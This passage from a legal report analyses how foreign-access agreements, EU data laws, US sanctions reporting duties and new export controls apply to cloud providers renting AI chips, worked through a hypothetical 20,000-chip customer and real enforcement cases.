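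Under the British agreement, the United Kingdom had issued 20,142 requests to American providers by October 2024, according to Balsillie Papers, or about 28 a day since the agreement took effect. A participant in DFRLab's workshops called the agreement highly valuable but no "silver bullet". Its limits on investigating the other country's nationals have mattered more than expected.

The agreements cannot require providers to be able to decrypt data, but they do not stop a government from doing so under its own law. Daskal says Britain used its agreement to support a decryption order against Apple, and she wants Congress to prohibit this. An AI developer that relies on encryption to protect its weights would have reason to worry about a similar order against its compute provider.

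### European limits on foreign demands

Three European laws affect a provider with customers or machines in the European Union. Two limit disclosure to foreign governments, and the third gives European investigators their own way to demand data.

#### GDPR Article 48

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data, which is information about identifiable people. Under Article 48, a foreign court judgment or agency decision that requires disclosure is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The European Data Protection Board's (EDPB) *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) explain how the EU's privacy regulators interpret this rule. According to National Law Review's summary, *EDPB Finalizes Guidelines on Data Transfers to Third Country Authorities* (2025), a provider needs both a legal basis for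 disclosing the data and a ground for sending it abroad, and a foreign request does not by itself provide either.

Article 48 still allows transfers on other GDPR grounds, including some narrow exceptions. But a provider that wrongly relies on one of these grounds risks a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover.

#### The Data Act

Much of what an AI developer cares about, such as its code, is not personal data. Article 32 of the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers non-personal data that cloud providers hold in the EU. Providers must take adequate technical, legal and organisational measures to prevent foreign governments from accessing this data where access would conflict with EU or member state law, such as trade secret law.

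As under the GDPR, a foreign order is enforceable if it is based on an international agreement. Without an agreement, if compliance would risk such a conflict, the provider may disclose the data only if the foreign legal system meets three conditions. It must require orders to be specific, proportionate and reasoned, allow a court there to review the provider's objection, and empower that court to take account of the interests that European law protects. Even then, the provider should hand over the minimum the order allows. It must also tell the customer first, unless the request is for law enforcement and needs secrecy to be effective.

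#### The e-Evidence Regulation

Since 18 August 2026, the e-Evidence Regulation has allowed authorities in one EU country to serve binding orders directly on a provider in another, as the lawyer Zach Judge-Raza explains in *EU e-Evidence* (2026). An American provider that serves customers in the EU has to name an establishment or representative there to receive them. It normally has ten days to hand over the requested data, or eight hours in an emergency.

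The regulation covers services that process data for users only if storage is "a defining component" of the service. That clearly includes a cloud platform where a developer keeps its datasets and weights. A company that rents out only chips, with the data stored elsewhere, could argue that it is not covered. When the customer is a business, investigators should normally send the order to the business first, and go to its cloud provider only if they cannot identify the business or if approaching it might harm the investigation.

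The system has started unevenly. In March 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings against 22 member states that had not reported fully writing the accompanying directive into national law. DFRLab considered Ireland the most important gap, because most large American technology companies have their European establishments there. Ireland passed its legislation on 15 July, about a month before the orders became available.

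The SCA may forbid an American provider to comply with an order for content. Article 17 of the regulation lets the provider object, and a court in the country that issued the order then weighs factors such as each country's connection to the case and the consequences for the provider. Most participants in DFRLab's workshop on the regulation thought this procedure would achieve little, because it relies on a judge's discretion and no court has yet applied it. They wanted an EU–US agreement instead. That would be better for the provider, which currently risks breaking one country's law while a judge in the other decides how much weight to give that risk.

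### A French customer with chips in Ireland

Suppose the customer in the worked example is French, its 20,000 chips are in Ireland, and its provider is American. The FBI suspects the customer of training on stolen source code, and a US judge issues a warrant for the training data and the model's weights.

American law requires the provider to comply because the provider controls the data. It can't use the CLOUD Act's procedure for objecting, since neither France nor Ireland has an agreement with the United States. It can ask the judge to consider comity, but it could easily lose if the stolen code belonged to an American company.

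Which European law applies depends on what the files contain. If the training data contains medical records, Article 48 of the GDPR applies to them, and a US warrant alone is not a sufficient reason to hand them over. Ordinary source code comes under the Data Act, which sets three conditions for disclosure. A US warrant would probably meet the first two, because it has to be specific and a judge can hear the provider's objection. The third is harder to meet, because it requires that the court be able to take account of interests protected by European law. If American judges cannot consider comity when they enforce a warrant, the provider may not be able to disclose the code lawfully in Europe either. The model's weights could come under either law, because European regulators do not assume that a model trained on personal data contains none.

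The safest solution is for the prosecutor to ask Ireland for help under the two countries' mutual legal assistance treaty. An Irish order would give the provider a sound basis in European law for disclosing the data. In the meantime, the prosecutor could send the provider a preservation request, which under the CLOUD Act also covers data stored abroad. But the request lasts only 180 days, even with a renewal, and the treaty process may take longer.

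The chip-hours are much easier to get. An American provider probably keeps its billing records in the United States, so a court order for them may not raise any question about data held abroad. The Data Act would not protect them there, because it covers only data held in the EU. Article 48 might still apply to the names of French employees in the account file, but it would not protect the number of chips their company rented.

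Now suppose French police want the same information about the same customer. The position is roughly reversed:

| Who asks the American provider | Content | Customer records |
|---|---|---|
| US investigators | US law compels disclosure, even from Ireland. EU law may forbid it. | US law compels disclosure. EU law matters mainly for personal data and for records held in the EU. |
| British or Australian investigators using an agreement | The SCA allows disclosure if the order meets the agreement's conditions. | Same as for content |
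| French investigators | The SCA generally forbids disclosure. | The SCA probably allows disclosure. |

French police could also ask the United States for help under a treaty, the slow process that the e-Evidence Regulation was meant to avoid.

### Keeping data away from American providers

Some European governments would rather use providers that the United States cannot compel. France's SecNumCloud certification for cloud services includes legal and technical safeguards against demands from outside the EU. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, which would set EU-wide sovereignty criteria for public contracts. According to DFRLab, the criteria have four levels, ranging from storing data in Europe to full European ownership and control. Only the stricter levels would address the CLOUD Act, since an American company with servers in Europe still has to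 obey a US warrant.

The US government is trying to prevent these rules. On 23 November 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to defend the CLOUD Act to foreign officials by 19 December, according to the International Business Times' *The U.S.'s Reach Into Foreign Data is Facing Pushback* (2026), which cites a cable that Reuters had seen. EconoTimes' *Reuters: Rubio Memo Tells Diplomats To Challenge Foreign CLOUD Act Objections* (2026) reports that Rubio wrote that the Act "should not be conflated with China's data access rules".

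Rubio has a point, because a US warrant for content requires probable cause and a judge's approval. But these safeguards don't address the main concern of a French developer who fears that the US government could obtain its weights without review by a French court.

### May a provider volunteer records to a foreign government?

Foreign governments are not "governmental entities" under the SCA. So the provider in the worked example might be free to tell the British or Chinese government about the 20,000-chip rental, even though it must not tell the Commerce Department.

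The best argument against this reading is that it makes the CLOUD Act's exception for records ordered under an executive agreement redundant. But Congress added the same words to the list of exceptions for content, where providers needed them, and may have repeated them for records to be safe. A court would probably hesitate to rewrite a clear definition because of one redundant exception. DFRLab also describes the SCA as restricting disclosures of *content* to foreign governments.

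The provider would therefore have to look to other laws. The most serious is probably the Economic Espionage Act, which makes it a crime to pass on a trade secret without authorisation, knowing that this will benefit a foreign government. An individual can face up to 15 years in prison. A developer's computing use could be a trade secret if the developer takes reasonable steps to keep it confidential and rivals would find it valuable. Both seem likely for a frontier developer.

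The contract may also forbid the disclosure, and the GDPR would restrict the transfer of any names and login addresses it covers. A Justice Department rule restricts transfers of Americans' bulk sensitive personal data, including health, financial and location data, to countries such as China, but it does not cover the number of chips a company rents.

These laws don't block every disclosure to a foreign government. A provider with a loosely worded contract could probably tell a foreign government about a customer that had never treated its computing use as secret. A foreign demand is harder to resist than a foreign request, because many contracts allow disclosures that the law requires. If another country ordered American providers operating there to report large training runs, the Stored Communications Act (SCA) would probably not stop them from complying, even though it may prevent them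 from filing the same report with the US government.

### The Israeli cloud contract

A foreign government may also want to know when someone else has demanded its data. In October 2025 the *Guardian*, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported on Project Nimbus, the contract under which Google and Amazon have provided cloud services to the Israeli government since 2021. According to the reports, which drew on leaked documents, Israel feared that a foreign court might order the companies to hand over its data and forbid them to disclose the order. The contract therefore required the companies to warn Israel by sending it a coded payment.

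The amount would identify the country by its international dialling code. A payment of 1,000 shekels would mean the United States (+1), and 3,900 shekels would mean Italy (+39). If the company could not reveal even the country, it would pay 100,000 shekels. It would have to pay within 24 hours of handing over the data.

Amazon denied having any processes for getting around its duty to keep lawful orders confidential. Google said the suggestion that it would evade its obligations to the United States or any other country was categorically wrong. Israel's finance ministry also denied compelling companies to break the law. The reports did not establish that either company had ever sent such a payment.

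A company that sent Israel a coded payment of 1,000 shekels while under a US secrecy order would very probably violate the order, because the payment reveals the demand to anyone who knows the code. The CLOUD Act lets a provider under a secrecy order tell a foreign government about a demand for the content of that country's nationals or residents, but only if the country has an agreement in force, which Israel does not have.

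Israel's underlying worry is the one Kris's data proxies are meant to address. A proxy would contest the demand in court but keep it secret from the customer. The reported payments would instead have been a way to inform the customer of the demand without the court's permission.

### Allied objections to American reporting rules

The disputes above mostly concern investigations of particular customers, but the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required American cloud companies to report foreign customers that train large AI models. In *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, Allison and Triolo (2024) warned that allies might see the proposal as a repeat of the CLOUD Act, which had already caused a political backlash in France.

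A group of French AI experts had raised the issue in a report to President Emmanuel Macron, citing concerns about privacy and trade secrets. They also thought the American plans could "reinforce American dominance" by slowing AI development elsewhere. Allison and Triolo suspected that the objection partly reflected the influence of Mistral AI, a French developer with access to Macron, though that would not make it wrong. The reports required under the American plans would have covered the expected size and dates of a training run, details of the model, and the customer's cybersecurity practices, including past breaches. This information would help a competitor guess when a rival model was coming, or help a thief steal the model.

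Allies also worried about losing access. Commerce would have been able to order a provider to cut off a foreign customer it considered a cybersecurity risk, and other governments did not know how it would judge that risk. American officials could reply that the reporting rule would initially affect only a handful of companies. That should reassure a small French business that rents a server, but not Mistral, which would probably be one of those companies.

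Allison and Triolo proposed that developers report to their own governments, which would share selected information under agreed rules. A French developer would report its training run to France, and the American provider would only confirm that the developer had reported. This would keep most of the sensitive detail from the United States, and the developer could describe its model more accurately than the provider could.

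The plan's weakness is that it depends on governments trusting each other's reporting systems, and many developers are based in countries that might not join. Allison and Triolo thought China would be more likely to accept a multilateral scheme than a US one, but expected even that to be very difficult.

If the provider confirmed to a US agency that a particular French customer had filed its report, the confirmation would reveal that the customer was renting enough chips to have to file one. Under the SCA, the provider would normally need the customer's consent before giving it.

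## Sanctions: refusing, blocking and reporting particular customers

US sanctions law requires a compute provider to refuse some customers and freeze the property of others. The provider must report these actions to the Treasury Department, usually within ten business days and without waiting for a subpoena. The report names the customer, even though the Stored Communications Act (SCA) generally forbids providers to volunteer customer records to a US agency.

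Most sanctions programmes are based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute that lets the president restrict dealings with foreign countries and people after declaring a national emergency. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the Treasury, writes and enforces the detailed rules. These rules apply to every "US person", including companies incorporated in the United States and their foreign branches.

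### Whom a provider may not serve

OFAC's main list, the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List (SDN List), names people, companies and other organisations that Americans may not deal with without an OFAC licence. Embargoes apply to places, and have long covered Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russian-occupied Crimea. A provider generally may not rent chips to a customer in these places, even if the customer is on no list. The United States removed its main Syrian sanctions regulations in 2025, according to Thompson Hine's *OFAC Amends Remaining Syria-Related Sanctions Regulations* (2025), so older guides that include Syria are out of date. Sanctions remain on people linked to war crimes and drug trafficking under the former Assad government.

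OFAC also treats a company as blocked if people or companies on the SDN List together own 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly. If one listed person owns 30% of an AI developer and another owns 20%, the provider must block the developer, even if the developer itself is not on any list. A provider therefore needs to know who ultimately owns its customers, which is one of the facts it is least likely to have.

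Civil liability doesn't depend on fault. A provider that checks a customer carefully and is deceived by forged ownership papers has still broken the rules, although its care should reduce the penalty.

### Blocking the 20,000-chip customer

Suppose the customer in the worked example paid its $216 million in advance and is 60 days into the 90-day rental when OFAC adds the customer's majority owner to the SDN List. The provider must cut off the customer's access to the chips. It must also hold the $72 million paid for the remaining 30 days, generally in an interest-bearing account, until OFAC allows its release. Refunding the money, as a company normally would after ending a contract early, would be a violation.

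The customer's data and model weights are probably blocked too, because OFAC defines property to include intangible things. The provider could then neither send the weights to the customer nor safely delete them. It might have to store them for years without being able to read them.

The provider's report is due within ten business days. If OFAC listed the owner on Monday 1 March 2027 and the provider blocked the property that day, it would have until Monday 15 March. CustomsMobile's *Records and recordkeeping requirements*, a copy of the regulations as they stood in February 2026, sets out what the report must contain:

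- the provider's name and a contact
- the transaction, everyone who took part in it and where they are
- the sanctioned person and, if it isn't obvious, that person's interest in the property
- a description of the property, its location and its value in dollars
- the date of the block, its legal basis and what the provider did with the property
- copies of invoices, payment instructions and other relevant documents received in connection with the transaction.

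The provider may estimate a value it doesn't know, though unreleased model weights would be hard to price. If the customer paid in arrears and owed $72 million, the provider would report the balance as $0 and explain the debt in words. While it holds blocked property, it must also report every September what it held on 30 June.

### Rejecting an order

*OFAC Expands Reporting Requirements with Interim Rule*, by the law firm Hughes Hubbard, explains that a company rejects a transaction when sanctions prohibit it but nobody has an interest in it that the company must block. For example, a provider would normally reject an order from a private engineer in Iran who was not on a sanctions list.

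The provider must also report the rejection within ten business days. Until 2019 this duty applied only to US financial institutions that rejected transfers of funds. OFAC then extended it to all US persons and to sales of goods and services. *OFAC Now Requires US Persons to Report* (2019), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, called this a "major change".

It is less clear what counts as a rejection when software refuses the customer. Steptoe's *New OFAC FAQs Clarify Rules for Reporting of Rejected Transactions* says an American exporter may have to report a European order that it declines because it suspects the goods are going to Iran. A provider that declines an order for 500 chips on the same suspicion may also have to report it. But if its website automatically turns away a visitor with an Iranian IP address who has not ordered anything, there is probably no transaction to report.

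### Records, demands and deadlines

Anyone who engages in a transaction subject to OFAC's rules must keep full records of it for ten years, up from five before March 2025. OFAC's *Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations* (2025) explains that the change matches the time limit for bringing sanctions cases, which Congress had doubled. For blocked property, the ten years start only when the block ends.

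The duty does not cover every customer's account, but a provider can't know in advance which customers will turn out to have been blocked all along. A cautious provider therefore has reason to keep identity and billing records on all customers for ten years.

OFAC sometimes requires people to keep records but not to file reports. In a July 2026 rule, OFAC (2026) dropped the reporting condition from some licences that allow payments for legal services and required the people using them to keep records instead.

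The regulation *Reports to be furnished on demand* (eCFR) also lets OFAC require anyone to provide "complete information", under oath, about transactions its rules cover. The power extends to any property in which a foreign national has an interest, so read literally it covers the account of a French developer whom nobody suspects of wrongdoing. OFAC can issue an administrative subpoena for documents without going to a judge.

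Small companies receive these subpoenas too. Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026), a post on a sanctions blog, describes a California freight company with about a dozen employees that arranged a shipment from a sanctioned Chinese supplier and at first did not fully answer OFAC's subpoena. The company paid $175,015 to settle both matters.

Under the same regulation, OFAC may give financial institutions criteria for identifying blocked property and instruct them to report every transaction that fits. This provision mentions only financial institutions, so a compute provider is less likely to be instructed to search all its customers for a pattern.

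The table uses the maximum penalties from a Federal Register notice (2025). These maximums still apply in 2026 because a government shutdown stopped publication of the price data needed for the annual adjustment (Baker McKenzie, *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*, 2026).

| Duty | Time allowed | Maximum penalty for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Report blocked property or a rejected transaction | 10 business days | $3,642 if up to 30 days late, $7,289 if later. For blocked assets, a further $1,459 for every 30 days overdue, for up to five years |
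| File the annual report of blocked property | By 30 September | Same |
| Keep records | 10 years | $73,011 |
| Answer an OFAC demand | Set by OFAC | $29,150, or $72,876 if the suspected transactions exceed $500,000 |

If the provider reported the blocked $72 million a year late, it would owe at most $24,797 ($7,289 plus twelve payments of $1,459), far less than continuing to serve the customer would cost it.

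In September 2026 OFAC moved its penalty rules into a new part of the regulations and began removing more than 100 duplicate subparts, as *OFAC Overhauls Sanctions Rules, Expands Cuba and Iran Measures* (2026) reports. According to Baker McKenzie's summary (2026), the changes put OFAC's existing enforcement practice in writing.

### What IEEPA authorises and exempts

IEEPA authorises the OFAC regulations that impose duties to keep records and file reports. It lets the president require any person to keep a full record of transactions covered by the Act and to provide complete information about them under oath, before, during or after the transaction. The president has delegated this power to the Treasury.

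IEEPA also has exemptions. The president may not use it to regulate, directly or indirectly, personal communications that transfer nothing of value. Trade in "informational materials" in any format, such as books, films, photographs and news feeds, is also exempt, apart from some materials that export controls cover. If an exemption applies, the provider does not have to reject the transaction and so has no rejection to report.

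Renting chips for a training run is a paid service and probably isn't covered by the sanctions exemption for informational materials. OFAC reads the exemption as covering material that already exists, and a training run creates something new, though a developer might argue that model weights qualify because they are a file of numbers that anyone can copy and publish.

A company that rents machines to host a website or chatbot has a better case. In 2020 two federal judges blocked restrictions that would have barred American companies from hosting the video app TikTok. The judges found that the restrictions probably exceeded the government's powers under IEEPA by indirectly regulating the videos and messages that users exchanged. But those restrictions applied to one app, and TikTok's owner was not on the SDN List. A court might be less sympathetic to a listed company that wanted to keep its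 servers.

### How Amazon and Microsoft missed sanctioned customers

Amazon paid $134,523 in 2020 to settle claims that it had served sanctioned customers between 2011 and 2018. The transactions that OFAC (2020) describes were worth about $269,000 in total and mainly involved cheap retail goods and services, rather than rented computing. The buyers included people in Crimea, Iran and Syria, staff at the embassies of sanctioned countries, and people on the SDN List. Some orders were for personal security products for people at Iran's embassies in Tokyo and Brussels.

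Amazon's screening software failed to flag the address "Yalta, Krimea" because it recognised neither the city nor the alternative spelling of Crimea. In several hundred cases it also missed names and addresses from the SDN List even though customers had spelled them correctly.

Amazon also reported some otherwise lawful transactions too late. When the United States imposed its embargo on Crimea, OFAC issued a general licence, a permission open to anyone who meets its conditions, so that companies could wind down their business there. One condition was that they report within ten days of finishing. Amazon reported 245 transactions on time but missed the deadline for another 362. Those 362 lost the licence's protection and became apparent violations.

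Microsoft's case is closer to cloud computing because Microsoft kept serving customers after selling them software, which they activated and managed partly through servers in the United States. According to OFAC (2023), Microsoft and its Irish and Russian subsidiaries sold or activated software licences and provided related services to more than 100 blocked parties and to users in embargoed places between 2012 and 2019. OFAC counted 1,339 apparent violations worth $12.1 million, all but 87 of them under the Ukraine- and Russia-related programme.

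Microsoft often didn't know who its customers were, because it sold through resellers that did not always pass on customers' names. When it did have the names, its screening did not combine a customer's name, address and tax number from different databases. The screening also missed companies owned by listed persons and names in Cyrillic or Chinese script. In some cases Microsoft failed to recheck existing customers promptly after OFAC changed the list. A compute provider that checked customers only when they signed up would miss the customer in the worked example, whose owner was added to the list on day 60.

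After Microsoft's screening rejected a subsidiary of Stroygazmontazh, a sanctioned Russian company, some Microsoft employees in Russia placed the subsidiary's orders under a pseudonym. *Microsoft To Pay Over $3.3m In Total Combined Civil Penalties* (2023), from BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, describes the agency's parallel case over customers on an export-control list. One was the corporation that builds Russia's warships, which received extra licences through the contracts of affiliates that were not on the list.

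Microsoft paid OFAC $2,980,265.86 and BIS $347,631, the latter reduced by a credit for the OFAC settlement. It closed the sanctioned customers' accounts, disabled their licence keys and began screening customers continuously. It also hired or assigned investigators who together worked in 16 languages.

### What a provider gains by coming forward

Amazon and Microsoft both discovered the problems themselves and told OFAC, which calls this voluntary self-disclosure and generally halves the starting penalty for it. OFAC also considers whether a case is "egregious", which depends mainly on how reckless or deliberate the conduct was and how much it harmed the aims of the sanctions.

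The legal maximum under IEEPA is $377,700 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A person who breaks the rules wilfully can also face a criminal fine of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison, according to the penalty provisions on CustomsMobile. If the provider had rented the 20,000 chips to a blocked customer for the full 90 days, and OFAC treated the $216 million rental as one violation, these would be the starting civil penalties:

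| | Not egregious | Egregious |
|---|---|---|
| Provider came forward | $188,850 | $216 million |
| Provider did not | $377,700 | $432 million |

The columns differ so much because OFAC caps the starting penalty for ordinary cases but not for egregious ones. If OFAC counted three monthly invoices as separate violations, the figures on the left would triple and those on the right would stay the same. OFAC then adjusts the starting penalty for factors such as cooperation. Microsoft ultimately paid OFAC half its starting penalty, while Amazon received no further reduction.

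In October 2026 Extreme Networks, which supplies AI and cloud networking equipment, settled nine apparent violations over equipment and services for a company majority-owned by a sanctioned Russian arms maker, according to Mr. Sanctions' *October 27, 2026* (2026). The orders named another company as the end user, and Extreme missed obvious clues, according to Mr. Sanctions' *AI Corner* (2026). OFAC considered the case egregious but gave Extreme credit for coming forward. The starting penalty was $1,699,650, or $188,850 per apparent violation, and OFAC took off a further 10%. Appel's *Extreme Networks accepts DOJ "near-miss" non-prosecution agreement for alleged sanctions violations* (2026) puts the total at more than $2.5 million, including a parallel Justice Department case.

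IPI Partners, a private equity firm that invests in data centres, agreed in December 2025 to pay $11,485,352 over 51 apparent violations that OFAC considered non-egregious, according to Hughes Hubbard's *Sanctions in a Snap*. The firm had not reported them to OFAC itself. The case concerned money linked to the sanctioned Russian oligarch Suleiman Kerimov, so better checks on people renting computing would not have prevented the apparent violations.

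OFAC does not appear to have penalised any company for renting AI chips to a blocked customer. This is weak evidence that no company has rented chips to one, because OFAC brings few public cases. Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026) counted 14 in 2025, across all industries.

### Does the SCA allow a sanctions report?

A blocking report gives the Treasury a customer's name, payment details and invoices without a subpoena, court order or warrant. The SCA forbids this disclosure unless one of its exceptions applies, and none mentions sanctions. Congress wrote an exception for the reports of child sexual abuse material that federal law requires, which suggests it knew how to exempt a mandatory report when it wanted to. No court appears to have decided whether a provider covered by the SCA may file a blocking report.

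Some rejected orders do not raise this problem, because the SCA protects records about a service's subscribers and customers, and someone the provider turned away at sign-up arguably never became either. The problem remains for existing customers, such as the one with 20,000 chips.

#### Looking for an exception

The simplest solution is to get the customer's consent through a contract that specifically allows the provider to report the customer's identity, payments and usage to OFAC. If a blocked company rents the chips through a shell company, the shell company is the customer that consents.

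The SCA's exception for legal process covers disclosures that section 2703 authorises, and that section lists particular documents, such as subpoenas and warrants, but not standing regulations. This weakens the argument a provider without consent could make, that the regulation compels the report as a subpoena would. An OFAC administrative subpoena probably does qualify, although IEEPA refers to requiring records and doesn't use the word "subpoena". Even if it qualifies, the subpoena probably would not cover an invoice that shows the number of chips and hours.

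The exception for protecting the provider's rights or property also fits poorly. If avoiding a fine for failing to report were enough to qualify, any agency could create an exception to the SCA by attaching a fine to a reporting rule. The emergency exception is unlikely to cover most frozen accounts.

#### IEEPA against the SCA

OFAC's best argument is that IEEPA itself authorises the reports, because it allows the president to require them from "any person". OFAC could then answer the objection Salgado and Litt made to the Commerce Department's proposal, that a regulation can't override a statute, by saying that its own regulation carries out another statute. The SCA is more specific about computing providers, and IEEPA about sanctions. Congress amended both in the Patriot Act of 2001, which added the SCA's present ban on volunteering customer records, but did not say which should prevail.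 Courts generally try to give effect to both statutes, and could do so here by treating required sanctions reports as an implied exception to that ban.

This argument would be hard to confine to sanctions, because Commerce also relied on IEEPA for its 2024 proposal. If IEEPA's reporting power overrides the SCA for a blocked customer, Commerce could argue that it also does so for any foreign customer training a large model. A court might distinguish blocking reports because they help enforce an existing prohibition against a particular customer. But IEEPA's reporting power also covers property in which any foreign national has an interest, so the statute's text offers little support for that distinction.

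In practice, a provider should file the required report. IEEPA protects people from liability for acting in good faith in reliance on the Act or its regulations, and the SCA has a defence for good-faith reliance on a statutory authorisation, so a blocked customer is unlikely to win damages. The provider should still leave the customer's stored files out of the report, because they are content and OFAC's form doesn't require them.

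#### Self-disclosure is riskier

A provider that reports its own past violations has a weaker legal basis for identifying customers, because no regulation requires the report. It could argue that it is protecting its property, since it may face a penalty of hundreds of millions of dollars. But it can usually leave customers' names out of its first report. It could tell OFAC when the violations happened, how much they were worth and why its screening failed, and let OFAC subpoena the names.

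That approach could put the discount at risk. To qualify under OFAC's guidelines, a company must come forward before the government discovers the violation and provide enough detail within a reasonable time. Answering a subpoena does not itself count as self-disclosure. The provider should ask OFAC to confirm in writing that a subpoena for the names will not disqualify it from the discount. A subpoena probably can't cover chip-hours, so the provider would still need the customer's consent or another exception to disclose them.

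The Amazon and Microsoft settlements do little to resolve this. Both companies gave OFAC detailed information, and neither notice mentions the SCA. But Amazon's disclosures were mostly about shop orders and Microsoft's about software licences, so much of the information probably fell outside the SCA.

### Why the size of the rental does not matter

A sanctions report is event-triggered and depends on who or where the customer is, not on how much computing it uses. The provider would have had nothing to report to OFAC about the 20,000-chip customer, however large its training run, if the customer's owner had never been added to the SDN List. But it would have to report a blocked person's rental of one server for $20 a month.

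The provider also doesn't have to report how much computation the customer performed or what it was training. OFAC might work some of this out, because the frozen $72 million represents 14.4 million unused chip-hours at $5 per chip-hour, and an attached invoice might give the number of chips. But OFAC would learn this only about customers who matched a sanctions rule, so it couldn't tell from its files who was training the largest models.

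A provider that decides for itself whether sanctions apply may be wrong, for instance because an innocent customer has the same name as a listed person. OFAC has a procedure for releasing property blocked by mistake, but by then the agency has the customer's name and invoices.

### British and European reports

In Britain, the main duty to report sanctioned customers falls on particular kinds of business, such as banks, law firms, accountants and cryptocurrency exchanges. They must tell the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation, part of the British Treasury, as soon as practicable if they know or reasonably suspect that they are dealing with a sanctioned person. This duty does not cover an ordinary cloud company, but the company must still freeze a sanctioned customer's assets and answer the office's requests for information.

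The European Union's rules are broader. The main EU regulation freezing assets over Russia's actions in Ukraine requires everyone to report frozen assets to their national authority within two weeks. This duty expressly overrides confidentiality rules. A similar provision in IEEPA or the SCA would settle most of the American dispute.

European privacy law can also conflict with OFAC's ten-year retention period. PolicyRisk's *Treasury Demands You Stash Sanctions Papers for 10 Long Years Now!* (2025) points out that EU money-laundering rules can require financial firms to delete personal transaction records after five years. Those rules seldom apply to compute providers, but the GDPR bars any company from keeping personal data longer than it needs. An American provider with European customers could reduce the conflict by keeping company names and invoices for ten years and deleting employees'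 login details sooner, unless they relate to a transaction that OFAC's rules cover.

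## Export controls on rented computing

Until November 2026, a Chinese developer that could not lawfully buy 20,000 advanced American chips could generally rent them instead. US export controls restrict sending goods, software and technology abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers them, had held since 2009 that renting out computing power sends nothing abroad. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence for chips in foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies from China and some other countries. A provider that applies for the licence must tell BIS about its customer.

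Unlike sanctions, the new export control depends on the size of the rental, so a provider needs to know who ultimately owns a customer and how many chips that customer uses.

### Why renting a chip was not an export

In October 2008 a company asked BIS how the export rules applied to cloud computing. BIS (2009) answered in an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity is not an export, because the provider does not ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the user. If the customer later exports the results of its computing, the provider is not the exporter, because the customer gets the main benefit. BIS concluded that a provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

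Under the opinion, a provider that sent the customer non-public technical instructions could still be exporting those instructions. American companies also needed a licence for any service, which BIS took to include cloud computing, if they knew it would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere.

BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to software that customers use in the cloud without downloading it. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), these opinions addressed particular facts, and BIS never intended them as a complete set of rules. But the 2014 opinion let the online software industry grow quickly, because companies did not have to treat every foreign user's access as a possible export.

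This reasoning works well if the aim is to stop someone from getting an object. But BIS began restricting advanced chips in 2022 because of what China could do with the computing power, and a customer can get the same computing power by renting.

### How section 744.24 works

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds section 744.24, which requires anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips to get a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide a "significant volume" of computing to certain companies. It does not redefine renting out computing as exporting.

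Under the export regulations, a change in how an item is used within a foreign country counts as an in-country transfer, even if the item never moves. If a data centre in Ireland buys chips for its European customers and later wants to rent them to a Chinese developer, the owner or operator must get a licence first. Morrison Foerster points out that this applies even to a company that took no part in the original export. The usual exemption for foreign-made products with a small share of American parts does not apply, so putting the chips into a foreign-made server does not remove the licence requirement.

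If the chips in an Ohio data centre have never left the United States, they have not been exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so section 744.24 does not appear to stop their owner from renting them to a Chinese company. BIS creates some doubt by referring to data centres "wherever located", but it also describes the restrictions as applying to shipments to "overseas data centers". The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that the rule "materially narrows" the old position but does not, on its face, entirely upend it.

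#### Which customers count

The section covers companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. It also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. A developer incorporated in Singapore and run from London would be covered if its ultimate parent were headquartered in Beijing.

BIS's description includes "direct or indirect access", so renting through a reseller does not avoid the control. A provider also cannot protect itself by not asking questions, because the regulations treat awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge, and officials can infer knowledge when someone deliberately avoids the facts. A provider that rents 20,000 chips to a newly formed reseller with one undisclosed client would be taking a serious risk.

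#### The exception for recommender systems

No licence is needed for commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security.

This exception depends on the customer's purpose, which a provider often knows only from the customer. A customer can switch the same chips from ranking videos to training a language model within a day. Billing records would look identical for both uses, and machine readings might not distinguish them. A careful provider would want a written description of the work and a contractual right to check it.

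#### Services that had already started

A data centre that was already supplying significant computing to a covered company has 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if it wants to continue. The rule requires it to "obtain" the licence, so applying by that date is not enough. A data centre that continues without one may "face future export restrictions", which could cut off its supply of new chips.

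If the 90-day rental in the worked example began before the rule came out, it would end just before this deadline. The provider would then need a licence only to renew it.

### How many chips reach the threshold

A "significant volume" of computing means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. The export regulations use the dense speed, which for the H100 is 989.5 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format.

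- 989.5 × 16 bits = 15,832 TPP per H100
- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96, so 758 chips exceed the threshold
- 20,000 × 15,832 = 316,640,000 TPP, about 26 times the threshold

In an eight-bit format, the H100 is twice as fast but each number has half as many bits, so its TPP is the same. This avoids the uncertainty about number formats that made SB 1047's definition of a computing cluster hard to apply. The H100's rating is consistent with BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which puts the H200, a similar chip with more memory, below 21,000 TPP. Both chips are far above 4,800 TPP, the threshold for the most strictly controlled category according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025).

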